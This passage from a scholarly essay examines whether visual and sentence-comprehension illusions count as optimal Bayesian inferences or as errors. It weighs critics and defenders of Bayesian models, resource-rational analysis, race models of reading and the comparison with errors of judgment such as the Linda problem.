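Modellers are just as free to choose how much each error matters. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump before the kick. Bar-Eli and colleagues argued that this is optimal if goalkeepers also care that letting in a goal feels worse when they didn't jump. Bowers and Davis reply that if goalkeepers had waited, a modeller could have called that optimal too, by assuming that they cared only about goals.

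In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, Jones and Love (2011) blame the modeller's freedom on the neglect of psychological mechanisms. They call the approach that ignores mechanisms "Bayesian Fundamentalism" and the one that considers them "Bayesian Enlightenment". Knowing the mechanism would reduce that freedom because, for example, recordings from neurons could show how noisy the evidence is. In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) also criticise adjustments made after the fact. They object to treating "probabilistic" as if it meant "optimal", since someone can reason with the wrong probabilities.

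Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, makes a broader attack, arguing that advocates present Bayesian inference as a mechanism in the brain but call it a metaphor when asked for details. The vocabulary makes this easier because a term like "precision" can mean how strongly neurons respond in one paper and how confident a person feels in another.

Much of this criticism concerns the free-energy principle, Friston's attempt to explain perception, action and learning as ways of minimising surprise. An individual model of an illusion can be right even if that principle is wrong. But Mangalam also complains that modellers rarely derive likelihoods from measured sensory noise, and this complaint applies to most of the models in the table.

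### Telling a strong prior from noisy evidence

The Gaussian formula shows why measuring the noise matters. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and the observer's measurement is 10. If the noise has variance 1 and the prior has variance 4, the estimate is 10 × 4/5 = 8. If the noise has variance 4 and the prior has variance 16, the estimate is 10 × 16/20, which is also 8. Any prior with four times the variance of the noise gives this answer. The size of an illusion therefore determines only the ratio of the two variances, and a modeller who can choose both can fit almost any shift towards the prior.

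Other measurements can separate the two observers.

| | Noise 1, prior 4 | Noise 4, prior 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from a measurement of 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Standard deviation of repeated estimates | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Difference between two values needed to pick the larger 84% of the time | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Average estimate for a true value of 10 after adding noise of variance 4 | 4.4 | 6.7 |

The second observer's estimates vary twice as much. But this variation can be misleading, because people also make errors when they report what they perceive. If the first observer's reports contained extra errors with a standard deviation of about 1.4, their total standard deviation would be 1.6, the same as the second observer's. Asking people which of two values is larger avoids much of this problem, because they don't have to report a number. The prior doesn't affect their choice either, since it shrinks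 both estimates by the same fraction.

Adding noise is a stricter test. Once the other measurements have fixed the noise and the prior, the model must predict the new estimate without any adjustable parameters. An observer who always multiplies by 0.8 will still give 8 on average, despite the added noise. The test assumes that observers can tell that the evidence has become worse, which Rideaux and Welchman's observers apparently couldn't when the speed of a grating jittered.

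A bias can also arise because an observer treats some errors as worse than others, and this explanation needs a separate test. Suppose an observer has almost no prior, and noise of variance 1, but considers overestimating by any amount 43 times as bad as underestimating by the same amount. This observer also does best to answer 8 when the measurement is 10. A measurement on the other side of the prior's mean distinguishes the two explanations. When the measurement is −10, the observers with a prior answer −8, while the one who tries to avoid overestimates answers −12.

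A Bayesian model can fail such tests. In the experiment on time intervals, Karaminis and colleagues measured each child's noise separately, and the autistic children's responses drifted towards the average much less than the model predicted.

### What the Bayesians replied

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, answered Bowers and Davis by distinguishing models from frameworks. Experiments can refute a model, which explains a particular phenomenon, but they can't directly refute a framework, which is a set of tools for building models. Griffiths and colleagues say the germ theory of disease and the theory of evolution are frameworks in this sense. A framework does well if its models keep making correct new predictions, and badly if they keep needing repairs.

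Griffiths and colleagues also deny that Bayesian models are unusually flexible. Someone who builds a neural network also makes choices, including its structure, learning rule and training examples. Many models of word recognition make common words easier to recognise in proportion to the logarithm of their frequency, only because this fits the data. Norris's model at least gives a reason for the effect of frequency, since a common word is more probable before the reader has seen anything. Griffiths and colleagues think Bayesian assumptions attract more criticism because modellers have to state them openly.

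This is a good answer to the claim that the whole approach is unscientific, but it doesn't defend any particular model. By Griffiths and colleagues' standard, the work on shaded discs and implausible sentences has been productive, because it led to experiments that researchers would otherwise have had little reason to run. The explanations of perceived speed and weight look worse, because researchers have had to add new priors or new assumptions about noise to accommodate results that didn't fit.

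Griffiths and colleagues also say that Bayesian modellers rarely aim to show that people are optimal, and instead use the optimal solution to explain why people behave as they do. Bowers and Davis (2012) disputed this in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* Their original article had quoted the claim by Chater and others (2006) that in core domains "human cognition approaches an optimal level of performance". Griffiths and colleagues' denial is particularly unconvincing for illusions, because Weiss and colleagues' title calls motion illusions "optimal percepts" and Peters and colleagues' 2018 title calls the material-weight illusion "Bayes-optimal".

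In their most interesting argument, Griffiths and colleagues object to some psychologists' description of perception as a "bag of tricks", a collection of separate shortcuts that usually work, because people don't judge one thing at a time. Someone looking at a desk has to work out its distance, its slant, the direction of the light and what is in front of what, and these conclusions have to agree with each other. The laws of probability keep a set of beliefs consistent, so a system that builds one coherent picture of the world should at least approximate them.

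But this argument predicts more coherence than some experiments have found. If people had a single picture of the lighting, they would assume the same light direction when judging shape and lightness, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that they don't. One box can also feel heavier than a stack that contains it, which shouldn't happen if people's judgments of weight were coherent. These results are easier to explain if perception relies partly on separate shortcuts, even if each is sensible on its own.

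### Dropping the question of optimality

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, propose that researchers stop asking whether behaviour is optimal. They reviewed the evidence that people fall short of optimal and sorted it into eight classes. For example, people trade speed against accuracy badly, misjudge how confident they should be, and give the wrong weights to different sources of evidence. The list also includes illusions and perceptual biases.

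Several of the classes involve the criterion, which is how strong the evidence has to be before someone answers "yes". Suppose a faint light appears on 80% of trials. The evidence averages 1 when it appears and 0 when it doesn't, with noise of variance 1. Someone who says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds 0.5 will be right 69% of the time. The best criterion, about −0.9, raises that to 81% with the same evidence. In research on illusions, a bad criterion can make people seem to perceive something differently when they only answer differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues had a similar worry about people who chose the more visible pattern when they couldn't tell which was faster.

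Rahnev and Denison argue that "optimal" is hard to define and that calling behaviour optimal explains little by itself. They recommend detailed models of the observer that explain behaviour across many tasks, and they collected hypotheses for others to test about why decisions are suboptimal. Following this advice would also reduce the flexibility that Bowers and Davis complain about, because a prior that has to work in five tasks is much harder to adjust than one that has to work in only one.

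Some commentators agreed that the question was badly posed but wanted to keep part of it. Summerfield and Li (2019), in *Perceptual suboptimality*, say that researchers should ask why people make suboptimal decisions. They answer that perceptual distortions help biological systems represent and process information efficiently. Stocker (2019), in *Credo for optimality*, points out that assuming optimality led researchers to many of the successful models, and proposes adding the brain's specific limits to that assumption instead of abandoning it.

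Wei and Stocker combined a limit on the nervous system's precision with a prior from photographs, and explained a bias in judging tilt that had looked anti-Bayesian. Bays tried to do the same for weight, but could fit people's judgements only with a prior about nine times as wide as the one measured from everyday objects. Adding such limits makes a model more informative if someone has measured them, but otherwise lets it fit a wider range of results.

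### Two ways of reading in competition

In research on language, two studies have directly compared inference and superficial reading as explanations. In Paape's 2024 experiment, people judged six kinds of faulty sentence, including the candle, head-injury, Russia and "ever" types. For every kind except the head-injury type, people chose "understood but incorrect" more often than "understood and correct". Paape treats the first answer as a sign of conscious inference and the second as a sign of superficial reading.

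Paape then modelled 22,884 answers and their timing as a race. While someone reads a sentence, superficial reading, inference and rejection run in parallel, and whichever finishes first determines the answer. In a simplified example with invented numbers, only superficial reading and inference compete. Superficial reading typically takes 8 seconds and inference 10, and the logarithm of each time has a standard deviation of 0.5. Superficial reading then finishes first 62% of the time. If a sentence slows superficial reading to 12 seconds, that falls to 40%. It would also fall to 40% if superficial reading still took 8 seconds and inference sped up to 6.7. The proportion of each answer is the same in both cases, but the times distinguish them, because people answer later in the first case and sooner in the second.

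For four kinds of sentence, including the candle type, faulty sentences slowed the process behind "understood and correct" and sped up the other two, compared with correct sentences. Across all sentences, inference was slower than superficial reading by somewhere between 0.2 and 9 seconds on average, and rejection was slower by 11 to 26 seconds.

However, the data don't fully justify the labels. Someone who reads a correct sentence carefully will also answer "understood and correct", so the process that Paape calls good-enough must also include careful reading. Its share of the answers therefore does not estimate how often people read superficially.

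The effect of task order is better evidence that inference takes effort. One hundred of the participants also solved 64 logic problems, and half of these participants did so before judging the sentences. Those who did the logic first gave fewer "understood but incorrect" answers and more of the other kinds. Paape suggests that they were tired and preferred to accept or reject a sentence outright. An ideal reader with unlimited resources wouldn't tire, but a resource-rational one might well make fewer inferences when tiredness made them harder.

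The evidence gives less support to the idea that some people are habitual "inferencers" and others "slackers", as Paape calls them. People who were more inclined to read candle sentences superficially tended to make fewer inferences about them. But across all sentence types, the average correlations between people's tendencies were close to zero, and adding measures of pedantry, charity and logical ability didn't improve the model's predictions.

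Paape's race model outperformed a noisy-channel model, but that noisy-channel model was rough and ignored how many words a repair would change and how common each construction is. The noisy-channel model still did better on slow "understood but incorrect" answers, as one would expect if repairing a sentence takes time. The race model gained most of its advantage from quick "understood and correct" answers.

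Cong and Rayz built on this work in a paper for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference. They had 24 people read sentences like "More Brazilians made sandwiches than the American did" and then answer questions such as "Who made fewer sandwiches?" They reasoned that someone who repaired the sentence would choose "Americans", since "than Americans did" is grammatical, while a superficial reader would choose the words that had just appeared.

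| Ending of the sentence | Chose "Americans" | Chose "The Americans" | Chose "The American" |
|---|---|---|---|
| than Americans did | 76.1% | 18.9% | 0.7% |
| than the Americans did | 4.0% | 90.7% | 1.5% |
| than the American did | 0.8% | 1.9% | 93.4% |

People nearly always repeated the words in the sentence, and GPT-4o-mini mostly did too. Cong and Rayz conclude that good-enough processing dominated in both. But the test works only if there is just one way to repair the sentence. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, people most often took comparative illusions to be about how many times something happened. Someone who reads the sandwich sentence as "Brazilians made sandwiches more than the American did" has repaired it and should still answer "The American". Asking whether the sentence compares numbers of people or numbers of occasions would be more informative. Readers who had inferred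 a particular sentence should answer consistently, while superficial readers might have no definite idea.

### Describing the problem and describing the mechanism

The two views may not compete if one describes the problem people solve and the other describes how they solve it. Griffiths and colleagues compare them to two explanations of how birds fly, one based on aerodynamics and the other on muscles and bones. Nobody would reject the aerodynamic explanation just because the anatomical one predicted a particular bird's movements more accurately. They argue that a correct account of the mechanism should always fit better, because it also covers the ways the mechanism falls short of the ideal solution.

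If so, readers could still be solving a problem of inference even though Paape's race model succeeded. But this defence is limited, because the noisy-channel model that did worse in the comparison also described a mechanism, in which readers take extra time to repair a sentence.

A shortcut can also approximate Bayes' rule without using it. Suppose that people store examples of past events and, when they meet something new, rely on the most similar ones. Common events supply more of the examples, so their frequency acts as a prior, and similarity acts as a likelihood. Griffiths and colleagues cite a proof that such a process can approximate certain Bayesian models. A reader who used memories of mothers, daughters and candles in this way could be described both as reading superficially and as making an approximate inference.

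Whether there is a real disagreement therefore depends on which Bayesian claim someone is making. Bowers and Davis distinguish "methodological" Bayesians, who use the ideal solution only as a benchmark, from "theoretical" ones, who think that the mind stores probability distributions and multiplies them, at least approximately. The first group can accept that the mind uses shortcuts. Griffiths and colleagues doubt that anyone belongs to the second group, at least when it is defined so strictly. But even when a methodological Bayesian says that an illusion is the best available answer, experiments can contradict that claim.

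The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when the evidence changes. If people use approximate inference, the prior should still have more influence when the evidence is noisier, and readers should become more willing to restore a missing word after seeing other sentences with missing words. A fixed shortcut gives no reason to expect either change.

Rewards for accuracy should also have different effects under the different explanations. If people are saving effort, paying them to avoid mistakes should weaken an illusion even when they get no new evidence. If they have already made the best use of noisy evidence, payment shouldn't help unless they can respond by gathering more evidence, for example by looking for longer. A resource-rational account agrees with the failure view here, since it also implies that people could do better by trying harder, but it further predicts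 how much more effort they should make for a given reward.

Readers' confidence could also help tell the explanations apart. In the numerical example with the candle, a reader who infers the meaning should be 91% sure of the sensible meaning of "The mother gave the candle the daughter", but only 34% sure of it for "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", because people are less likely to add "to" by mistake than to leave it out. Readers who choose the sensible meaning of both sentences should therefore be less confident about the second, whereas readers who only recognise a familiar event from the words should be about equally confident about both. Rahnev and Denison's review shows that people often misjudge their confidence, so the exact percentages would mean little, but readers who infer the meaning should still be more confident about the first sentence.

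## In what sense an illusion can be correct

People can agree about every experiment on an illusion and still disagree about whether the illusion is a mistake, because they judge it by different standards. The table applies five of these standards to the phantom lighthouse and to the common non-literal reading of the candle sentence, in which the daughter gets the candle.

| Standard | What it requires | Phantom lighthouse | Candle sentence |
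|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The percept or reading matches what is there | No, the only lighthouse is behind the viewer | Not the literal meaning, but perhaps what the writer meant |
| Inference | It follows from the evidence and the prior | Roughly, since the phantom appears about where the model predicts | In direction, but nobody has compared people's answers with how often writers make such slips |
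| Fit | The prior matches the environment | For solid surfaces, but a beam of light isn't one | For ordinary text, but less so for experiments with many absurd sentences |
| Function | The system does what selection favoured | Probably, if it judges everyday distances well | Probably, if it helps listeners understand speakers |
| Economy | The system makes the best use of limited resources | Unknown | Unknown, though people misread similar sentences even when they could reread them |

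The answers about function are the least certain. Reading is only a few thousand years old, so it must rely mostly on abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as listening. A system can also do its job well without being the best possible one. In *Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017), Chater and Oaksford give the eye as an example. Any small change to the lens or cornea would probably make the eye worse, but that doesn't make it the ideal optical device.

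A percept often meets one of these standards and fails another. A patient with schizophrenia who sees a hollow mask as hollow is accurate, but the inference is poor if it comes from giving a sound prior too little weight. The chickens raised in cages lit from below had a prior that suited the world their ancestors evolved in but not the one they lived in, so whether the prior "fits the environment" depends on which environment we mean.

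Function and accuracy can conflict when some errors cost more than others. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, note that taking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is much worse than confusing two edible ones. Suppose a mushroom has a 95% chance of being edible, a meal is worth 1 and poisoning costs 100. The expected value of eating it is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05

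A visual system that made such mushrooms look poisonous would serve its owner well while being wrong 19 times out of 20. (An animal could do equally well by seeing the mushroom accurately and being cautious about eating it.)

A prior's fit to the environment can also conflict with its function. Tyler (2022), in *The Nature of Illusions*, points out that a foraging animal mostly sees foliage, which it needs to ignore, while the fruit it needs is rare. A prior that matched these frequencies would favour "leaf" whenever the evidence was unclear, but a hungry animal should look again. Even a system that performs its function can be inefficient. The nerve that controls a giraffe's voice box, for example, runs down the neck and back up, although a much shorter route would work.

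Those who call illusions optimal usually have inference or economy in mind, and those who call them failures usually mean accuracy.

### Good errors and real mistakes

Gigerenzer defines a good error as one that a person is better off making than avoiding. A three-year-old who says "I gived" has applied the regular rule to an irregular verb. Irregular verbs are rare, so the regular rule is the best bet for a new verb, and a child who used only forms it had already heard would learn very slowly. Unlike this error, visual illusions can hardly ever be unlearned. But Gigerenzer argues that a visual system without them would register only what reaches the eye. That would not be enough, because perception has to go beyond the information it receives, and the irrelevant detail would overwhelm the mind.

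Gigerenzer's most convincing example comes from baseball. A fielder can catch a high ball by watching it and adjusting running speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This rule leads the fielder to the right place without any calculation of where that is, and fielders are in fact bad at saying where the ball will land. They also often trot towards it instead of sprinting and run in a slight arc, and coaches sometimes scold them for laziness. But someone who always ran as fast as possible in a straight line couldn't use the rule and might miss the ball.

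Here we can see what the supposed errors achieve, but it is harder to say what anyone gains from seeing a phantom lighthouse. Any benefit would come from the general rule that produces the illusion, and to establish it we would have to compare that rule with others the brain could have used. An observer who halves every measurement, in fog or in clear air, also goes beyond the evidence and makes systematic errors, but would do better by adjusting to the conditions. Gigerenzer's argument makes it very plausible that an intelligent system must make some errors, but gives much less reason to think that it must make these particular ones.

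A different defence comes from research on how people judge one another. *Errors and Mistakes* (Funder, 1987) defines an error as an answer in an experiment that doesn't match some model of how people judge or should judge, and a mistake as a wrong judgment about the real world. People who make many errors in the laboratory may make few mistakes outside it.

The Müller-Lyer figure seems to cause mainly errors, since people seldom need to compare two finned lines. Visitors to Lady Elliot Island who ask about the lighthouses offshore make a harmless mistake. The appeal that literally allowed any challenge to "stop us from saving our children from polio" is a mixed case, because it was real text but readers who overlooked its literal meaning still understood the appeal. Given Funder's distinction, both critics and defenders need to count how often an illusion misleads people in ordinary life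 and assess how much it harms them, which hardly anyone has done.

### An expected failure is still a failure

Critics can reply that predicting a failure doesn't turn it into a success. According to a machine learning theorem, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a system that does well in ordinary surroundings must do badly in some others. Some bias is therefore unavoidable, but it may still be a defect.

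Much of this dispute disappears once we say what the system has failed to do. Someone who sees equal lines as unequal has failed to see their lengths correctly, and in that sense Tyson's phrase "brain failure" is fair. But if Tyson is claiming only that human vision isn't perfect in conditions it didn't evolve for, few people would disagree.

Tyler makes a more careful case for treating illusions as errors. He defines an illusion as an experience that people can verify to be aberrant using the same sense. They first take what they see as real, then check it and find that it isn't. For example, they can lay a ruler along the café wall or pull a bent-looking stick out of the water. In an Ames room, which is built askew so that it looks rectangular through a peephole, two people of equal height appear to be very different sizes. If they swap places, one seems to grow and the other to shrink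 as they walk.

This definition excludes cases where only an expert could find a discrepancy. A table's solidity is not an illusion, because the table resists every finger that presses on it, even though physicists may say it is mostly empty space. Two mixtures of light with different wavelengths can look exactly alike, and no one can detect the difference by eye. Tyler counts such experiences as neither true nor illusory.

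In language, the test works better for some sentences than for others. Someone who rereads the candle sentence can usually see what it literally means. Rereading the head-injury sentence often doesn't help, and people may need to compare it with the missile sentence to notice the problem. They can still check it for themselves, but only by reasoning.

Tyler accepts that illusions may come from processes that are useful in general, but calls the illusions themselves maladaptive in the situations where they occur. Tyler also describes several illusions that seem to have no Bayesian explanation. In one, people look at a grey area surrounded by flickering noise. When the noise stops, they see twinkling in the grey area, where nothing had flickered. While the noise is on, a small grey patch gradually seems to fill with it, which might be a reasonable guess about a gap in the image. But the later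 twinkling also occurs in larger areas that never fill in, and it doesn't occur when the noise varies only in colour. Tyler attributes the twinkling to the way neurons are connected. This counts against the view that all illusions are inferences, though Gregory had already made an exception for after-images.

Tyler also gives the everyday example of looking down a long corridor, where the floor seems to rise, the ceiling to slope down and the walls to close in. Someone about to walk down it needs to know that the walls are parallel, so Tyler thinks an adaptive system should show them as parallel.

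A Bayesian may be able to explain the corridor's appearance by supposing that people underestimate the distance to its far parts, as they seem to with the lighthouse beam. For example, the width of a 2 m wide corridor covers an angle of 0.05 radians at a distance of 40 m. If viewers judge that part to be only 30 m away, they should see a width of 0.05 × 30, or 1.5 m. This explanation would need testing, because a lit corridor provides far more evidence about distance than a beam at night, so a prior should have less influence there.

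### Knowing the truth and still seeing the illusion

Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines knows that they are equal, but they still look unequal. The percept is inaccurate, and it also doesn't reflect evidence that the person has. If a ruler shows that two 10 cm lines match to within a millimetre, nobody who took this into account should judge one to be 2.5 cm longer than the other. The illusion may follow from the evidence in the image, but not from everything the person knows.

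The usual reply is that there are good reasons for perception to be isolated from belief. Consulting everything a person knows would take time, and expectations that changed what people saw could make false beliefs harder to correct. Suppose you are 80% sure that a friend is on a train, and a blurred figure who gets off looks as much like a stranger as like your friend. You learn nothing from this, so your odds should stay at 4 to 1. If your expectation makes the figure look like your friend, and you then treat what you saw as new evidence worth another 4 to 1, your odds will rise to 16 to 1, or 94%.

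This is a reasonable defence of the system, since keeping perception separate from belief may be the best policy overall. But it concedes that the policy sometimes shows people things they have excellent reason to reject. The separation is also incomplete. On the Bayesian account of the hollow mask, vision uses the general knowledge that faces are solid but disregards the particular knowledge that this mask is hollow. A full defence would have to explain why vision uses the first and not the second.

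The reply is much less useful for language. According to the noisy-channel account, readers use what they know about the world to understand sentences, so its supporters can't also say that comprehension is unaffected by knowledge. They could say that readers use general knowledge automatically and learn only slowly from being told about a particular sentence. That may describe how readers handle the head-injury sentence, but it doesn't explain why they are better off that way.

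### Whether "illusion" is a useful category

Rogers (2022) argues in *When is an illusion not an illusion?* that the whole dispute rests on a confused concept. If an illusion is a mismatch between perception and reality, we have to choose which physical property to compare perception with. In Edward Adelson's checker shadow picture, a light square in shadow and a dark square outside it send the same amount of light to the eye, but the first looks lighter. This is an illusion if we compare perception with the amount of light. If the picture showed a real chessboard, and we compared perception with the proportion of light each square reflects, viewers would be right.

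Rogers calls pictures of this kind facsimiles because they send the eye the same light as some other scene would. The Ames room is also a facsimile. No eye or machine looking through the peephole could tell it from a rectangular room, so Rogers thinks we should ask why rectangular rooms look rectangular. To make the point, Rogers pasted identical twins at two different sizes into a photograph of an ordinary room. The result gives the same impression as the Ames room, even though the room in the photograph isn't crooked.

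Rogers sorts most other illusions into two more classes. Some are "just how the system works", such as our inability to see very dim lights and the after-effects of looking at motion. Others occur because the experimenter has removed information that people normally use. The Müller-Lyer and Ponzo figures are in this second class, since thin lines on paper give little information about size and distance.

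The argument about facsimiles is convincing when two scenes send identical light to the eye, because nobody can then be blamed for failing to tell them apart. This covers the Cornsweet figure, where painted shading and uneven light would produce the same pattern. But Rogers also reports an experiment in which people looked at an Ames room with both eyes. The differences between the two eyes' views showed the room's true shape, yet people still saw the rectangular room suggested by perspective, which Rogers had not expected. With two eyes, the evidence is no longer the same as for a rectangular room, so we can again ask whether people made good use of it.

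It is also odd to say, as Rogers does, that effects stop being illusions for vision scientists once they are explained, because the same percept could then be an illusion in one decade and not in the next. Tyler had already objected to an earlier version of this view, arguing that a stick in water still looks bent to someone who understands refraction.

The facsimile argument doesn't fit illusory sentences, because "The mother gave the candle the daughter" looks different on the page from the same sentence with the missing "to" added. Readers have evidence that distinguishes the two sentences, and they either discount it or overlook it.

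### Approximate inference and limited resources

Even where the evidence is sufficient, finding the best conclusion may take more computation than a brain can manage. Lieder and Griffiths define the best method for a limited mind as the one, among those its brain can carry out, with the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

People don't have to solve this problem themselves. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, development and learning have already done most of the work.

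The best method by this measure can differ from the best inference. Suppose the evidence and prior make it 70% probable that a shaded disc is a bump. Someone who worked this out and always chose the more probable shape would be right 70% of the time. Someone else imagines a single possibility, drawn at random according to these probabilities, and reports that. This person will be right

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

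of the time. Taking a majority vote among more samples brings the figure closer to 70%, but each one takes time. The table assumes that a sample takes a tenth of a second and the rest of the task takes a second.

| Samples | Correct answers | Correct answers per second |
|---|---|---|
| None (a guess) | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 61% | 0.47 |
| 7 | 65% | 0.38 |

Taking one sample is therefore the best of the four policies for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible in a fixed time. Lieder and Griffiths describe an analysis of this kind by Vul and colleagues, who wanted to explain why people choose options roughly in proportion to their probability. Adams and colleagues' model of shaded discs also assumes that people choose this way.

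Arnon Levy, in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, argues that such results can't show that people are rational. (Arnon Levy, a philosopher, is not the Levy of the noisy-channel model.) Many philosophers hold that rational people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Most current Bayesian models of cognition assume that the mind uses methods that need less computation, because the exact calculation is too demanding. Arnon Levy argues that even if these models are completely successful, they show people departing from the rule.

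The main example is how people predict the behaviour of physical objects. In a 2013 model by Battaglia and colleagues, someone who looks at a tower of bricks estimates where the bricks are, runs rough mental simulations and sees whether the tower falls. People's answers fitted a model with only three to seven simulations. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues later found that people sometimes judged it more probable that the tower would fall with its red bricks ahead of the blue ones than that it would fall at all. The first outcome cannot be more probable, because it includes the tower falling. Supporters of the model explained the result by proposing that people simulate only part of the scene.

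Small samples can produce such contradictions even without partial simulation. Suppose the tower has a 60% chance of falling, and a 50% chance of falling with the red bricks in front. Someone who estimates each probability from its own three simulations will rank them the wrong way round about 25% of the time. These reversals would be random, whereas partial simulation could produce them systematically.

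One response is that people are at least approximately rational. Arnon Levy replies that a method counts as an approximation if someone deliberately uses it as an easier substitute for the exact solution, or if it comes close to that solution. Physicists' approximations usually meet both conditions. The mind's shortcuts generally meet neither, because people don't choose them deliberately and a handful of simulations may give an answer far from the correct one.

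The other response is to adopt economy as the standard of rationality. Arnon Levy objects that this changes the question from epistemic rationality, which concerns what to believe given the evidence, to practical rationality, which concerns how to achieve one's goals. The single-sample observer may be using time wisely, but still answers "dent" 30% of the time when the evidence favours "bump".

Lieder and Griffiths are not entirely consistent about whether they are proposing a new standard of rationality. At one point they say that resource-rational analysis is a "methodological device" and isn't meant as a standard for assessing people's judgments. Later, they call resource rationality "a more realistic normative standard" and suggest redefining a cognitive bias as a departure from it. Lieder (2020) explicitly redefines rationality as the best use of the mind's limited resources. Arnon Levy's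 argument doesn't undermine the methodological claim, but the redefinition is harder to defend because we would still need a word for believing what the evidence supports.

Arnon Levy mainly targets reasoning, and mentions only in passing that the argument might extend to some aspects of perception. The argument seems weaker for simple percepts. The best estimate of a single length or speed may need only one multiplication if the distributions are Gaussian, so the brain would not need to approximate. Where the mind does take shortcuts, we can measure how much accuracy it loses, as in the example with the disc, instead of asking only whether it conforms to Bayes' rule. The argument applies more strongly to sentences, because a reader can't compare every sentence that a writer might have intended.

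The distinction between epistemic and practical rationality is also less of a problem for vision scientists. Their definition of "optimal" has always included how bad each error would be, which is a practical consideration. So when they call a percept optimal, they aren't claiming that a perfectly rational person would believe it. The objection does hold against popular accounts that move from "optimal" to "rational" or "correct", because those accounts do make that claim.

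Economy is also a demanding standard when applied strictly. Lieder and Griffiths say that a shortcut must be the best one given people's limits, which researchers should ideally measure separately. They cite research showing that people gather too much information before making simple perceptual decisions, so people can fail the standard. They also expect good adaptation only where errors have had consequences. Misplacing a lighthouse has probably harmed very few people, so we have little reason to assume that the brain handles this situation in the most economical way.

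### What a reader should recover

A reader can be right about what a sentence's words mean or about what its writer meant. If a friend sends you the candle sentence in a hurried message, the daughter almost certainly received the candle, and you would misunderstand the message if you read it literally. In the experiments, however, psychologists wrote the absurd sentences on purpose, so a participant who gives the sensible reading is wrong about both the words and what the writer meant.

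Inferring more than the literal meaning is often a skill. Gigerenzer describes an experiment by Sher and McKenzie in which people poured half the water from a full glass into an empty one. Most people then handed over the previously full glass when asked for the half-empty one, and the previously empty glass when asked for the half-full one. Both descriptions were literally true of both glasses, but people took the choice of words as a clue to whether the glass had started full or empty.

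Someone who reads the head-injury sentence as advice to treat minor injuries has probably understood the writer too. But in Paape's experiment, most people also judged depth-charge sentences to be correct. They may have understood the writer's intention but misjudged the sentence. Knowing the intention is enough for a patient reading a leaflet, but a lawyer checking a contract or an editor checking the leaflet needs to know what the words literally mean.

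The defence by intention doesn't work equally well for every sentence. Readers who paraphrased "More people have been to Russia than I have" gave at least three different meanings, and a speaker would normally have intended only one of them. Mixing up "few" and "many" may even hide what the writer meant. The defence then depends on whether readers recover the intended message more often than they would by reading literally. Researchers could test this with real slips whose writers had explained what they meant.

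### Illusions and errors of judgment

The argument about visual illusions has also shaped research on reasoning. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who made errors of judgment a major field of research, compared these errors to illusions. In a 1982 passage that Gigerenzer quotes, they wrote that one can show an error of judgment by comparing people's answers with an established fact, such as the equality of two lines, or with an accepted rule of arithmetic, logic or statistics. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen, one of their first major critics, had called such errors "cognitive illusions" in 1981.

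Their best-known example is Linda, a bright, outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. About 85% of undergraduates thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. As with the tower of bricks, a combination of two things can't be more probable than either one alone. The error persists like a visual illusion. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew the right answer, but described "a little homunculus in my head" that kept insisting on the wrong one.

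Gigerenzer accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. Vision scientists commonly regard illusions as signs of an intelligent system, so errors of judgment might be too. "Probable" often means "plausible" in ordinary English, and listeners assume that a speaker has described Linda for a reason. When researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists, the error largely disappeared, and in one experiment nobody made it. On this view, participants who made the error were answering the question they thought the speaker meant, as readers of the candle sentence do.

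This explains the original answers well but weakens the comparison with vision. Rewording a question can remove the error, whereas telling people that two lines are equal doesn't make the lines look equal. People also tend to be more embarrassed by errors of reasoning, because they feel they could have avoided them.

Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016), in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, object to the comparison because they question whether visual illusions are errors. Kahneman had used a version of the Ponzo illusion to show how perception goes wrong. Felin and colleagues reply that its converging lines suggest a scene with depth, in which the upper bar really would be longer, while the experimenter asks about lengths on flat paper. They think that Kahneman, like many others, assumes an "all-seeing eye", a scientist who knows what is really there and judges other people's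 perceptions by that knowledge. They also disagree with Gigerenzer, because they doubt that animals gradually learn the true nature of their environment and think that what an animal perceives depends on what kind of animal it is.

They are right that the experimenter's question partly determines what counts as an error, and Rogers makes much the same point. But they go too far when they say that nobody can measure luminance objectively. A light meter does, and that measurement is enough for Gregory's definition of an illusion. Whether people were trying to judge luminance is a separate question.

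In the debate published by Chater and colleagues, Chater and Oaksford reply that many judgments of rationality need no outside view. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk and milk to coffee would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. We can see the problem without knowing which drink is best, because the preferences conflict. By contrast, most explanations of perception measure success against something outside the person, and Chater and Oaksford accept that the objection has some force there. They still defend such explanations, because biologists use the same method when they explain the heart as a pump.

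This difference limits the comparison between the two kinds of error. We need a ruler to show that someone has misjudged the Müller-Lyer lines, but in the Linda problem we need only compare a person's two answers, provided that the person understood "probable" and "and" as the experimenter did. A few perceptual illusions resemble the Linda problem in this respect. When one box feels heavier than a stack that contains it, we don't need to weigh anything to see that the two judgments conflict.
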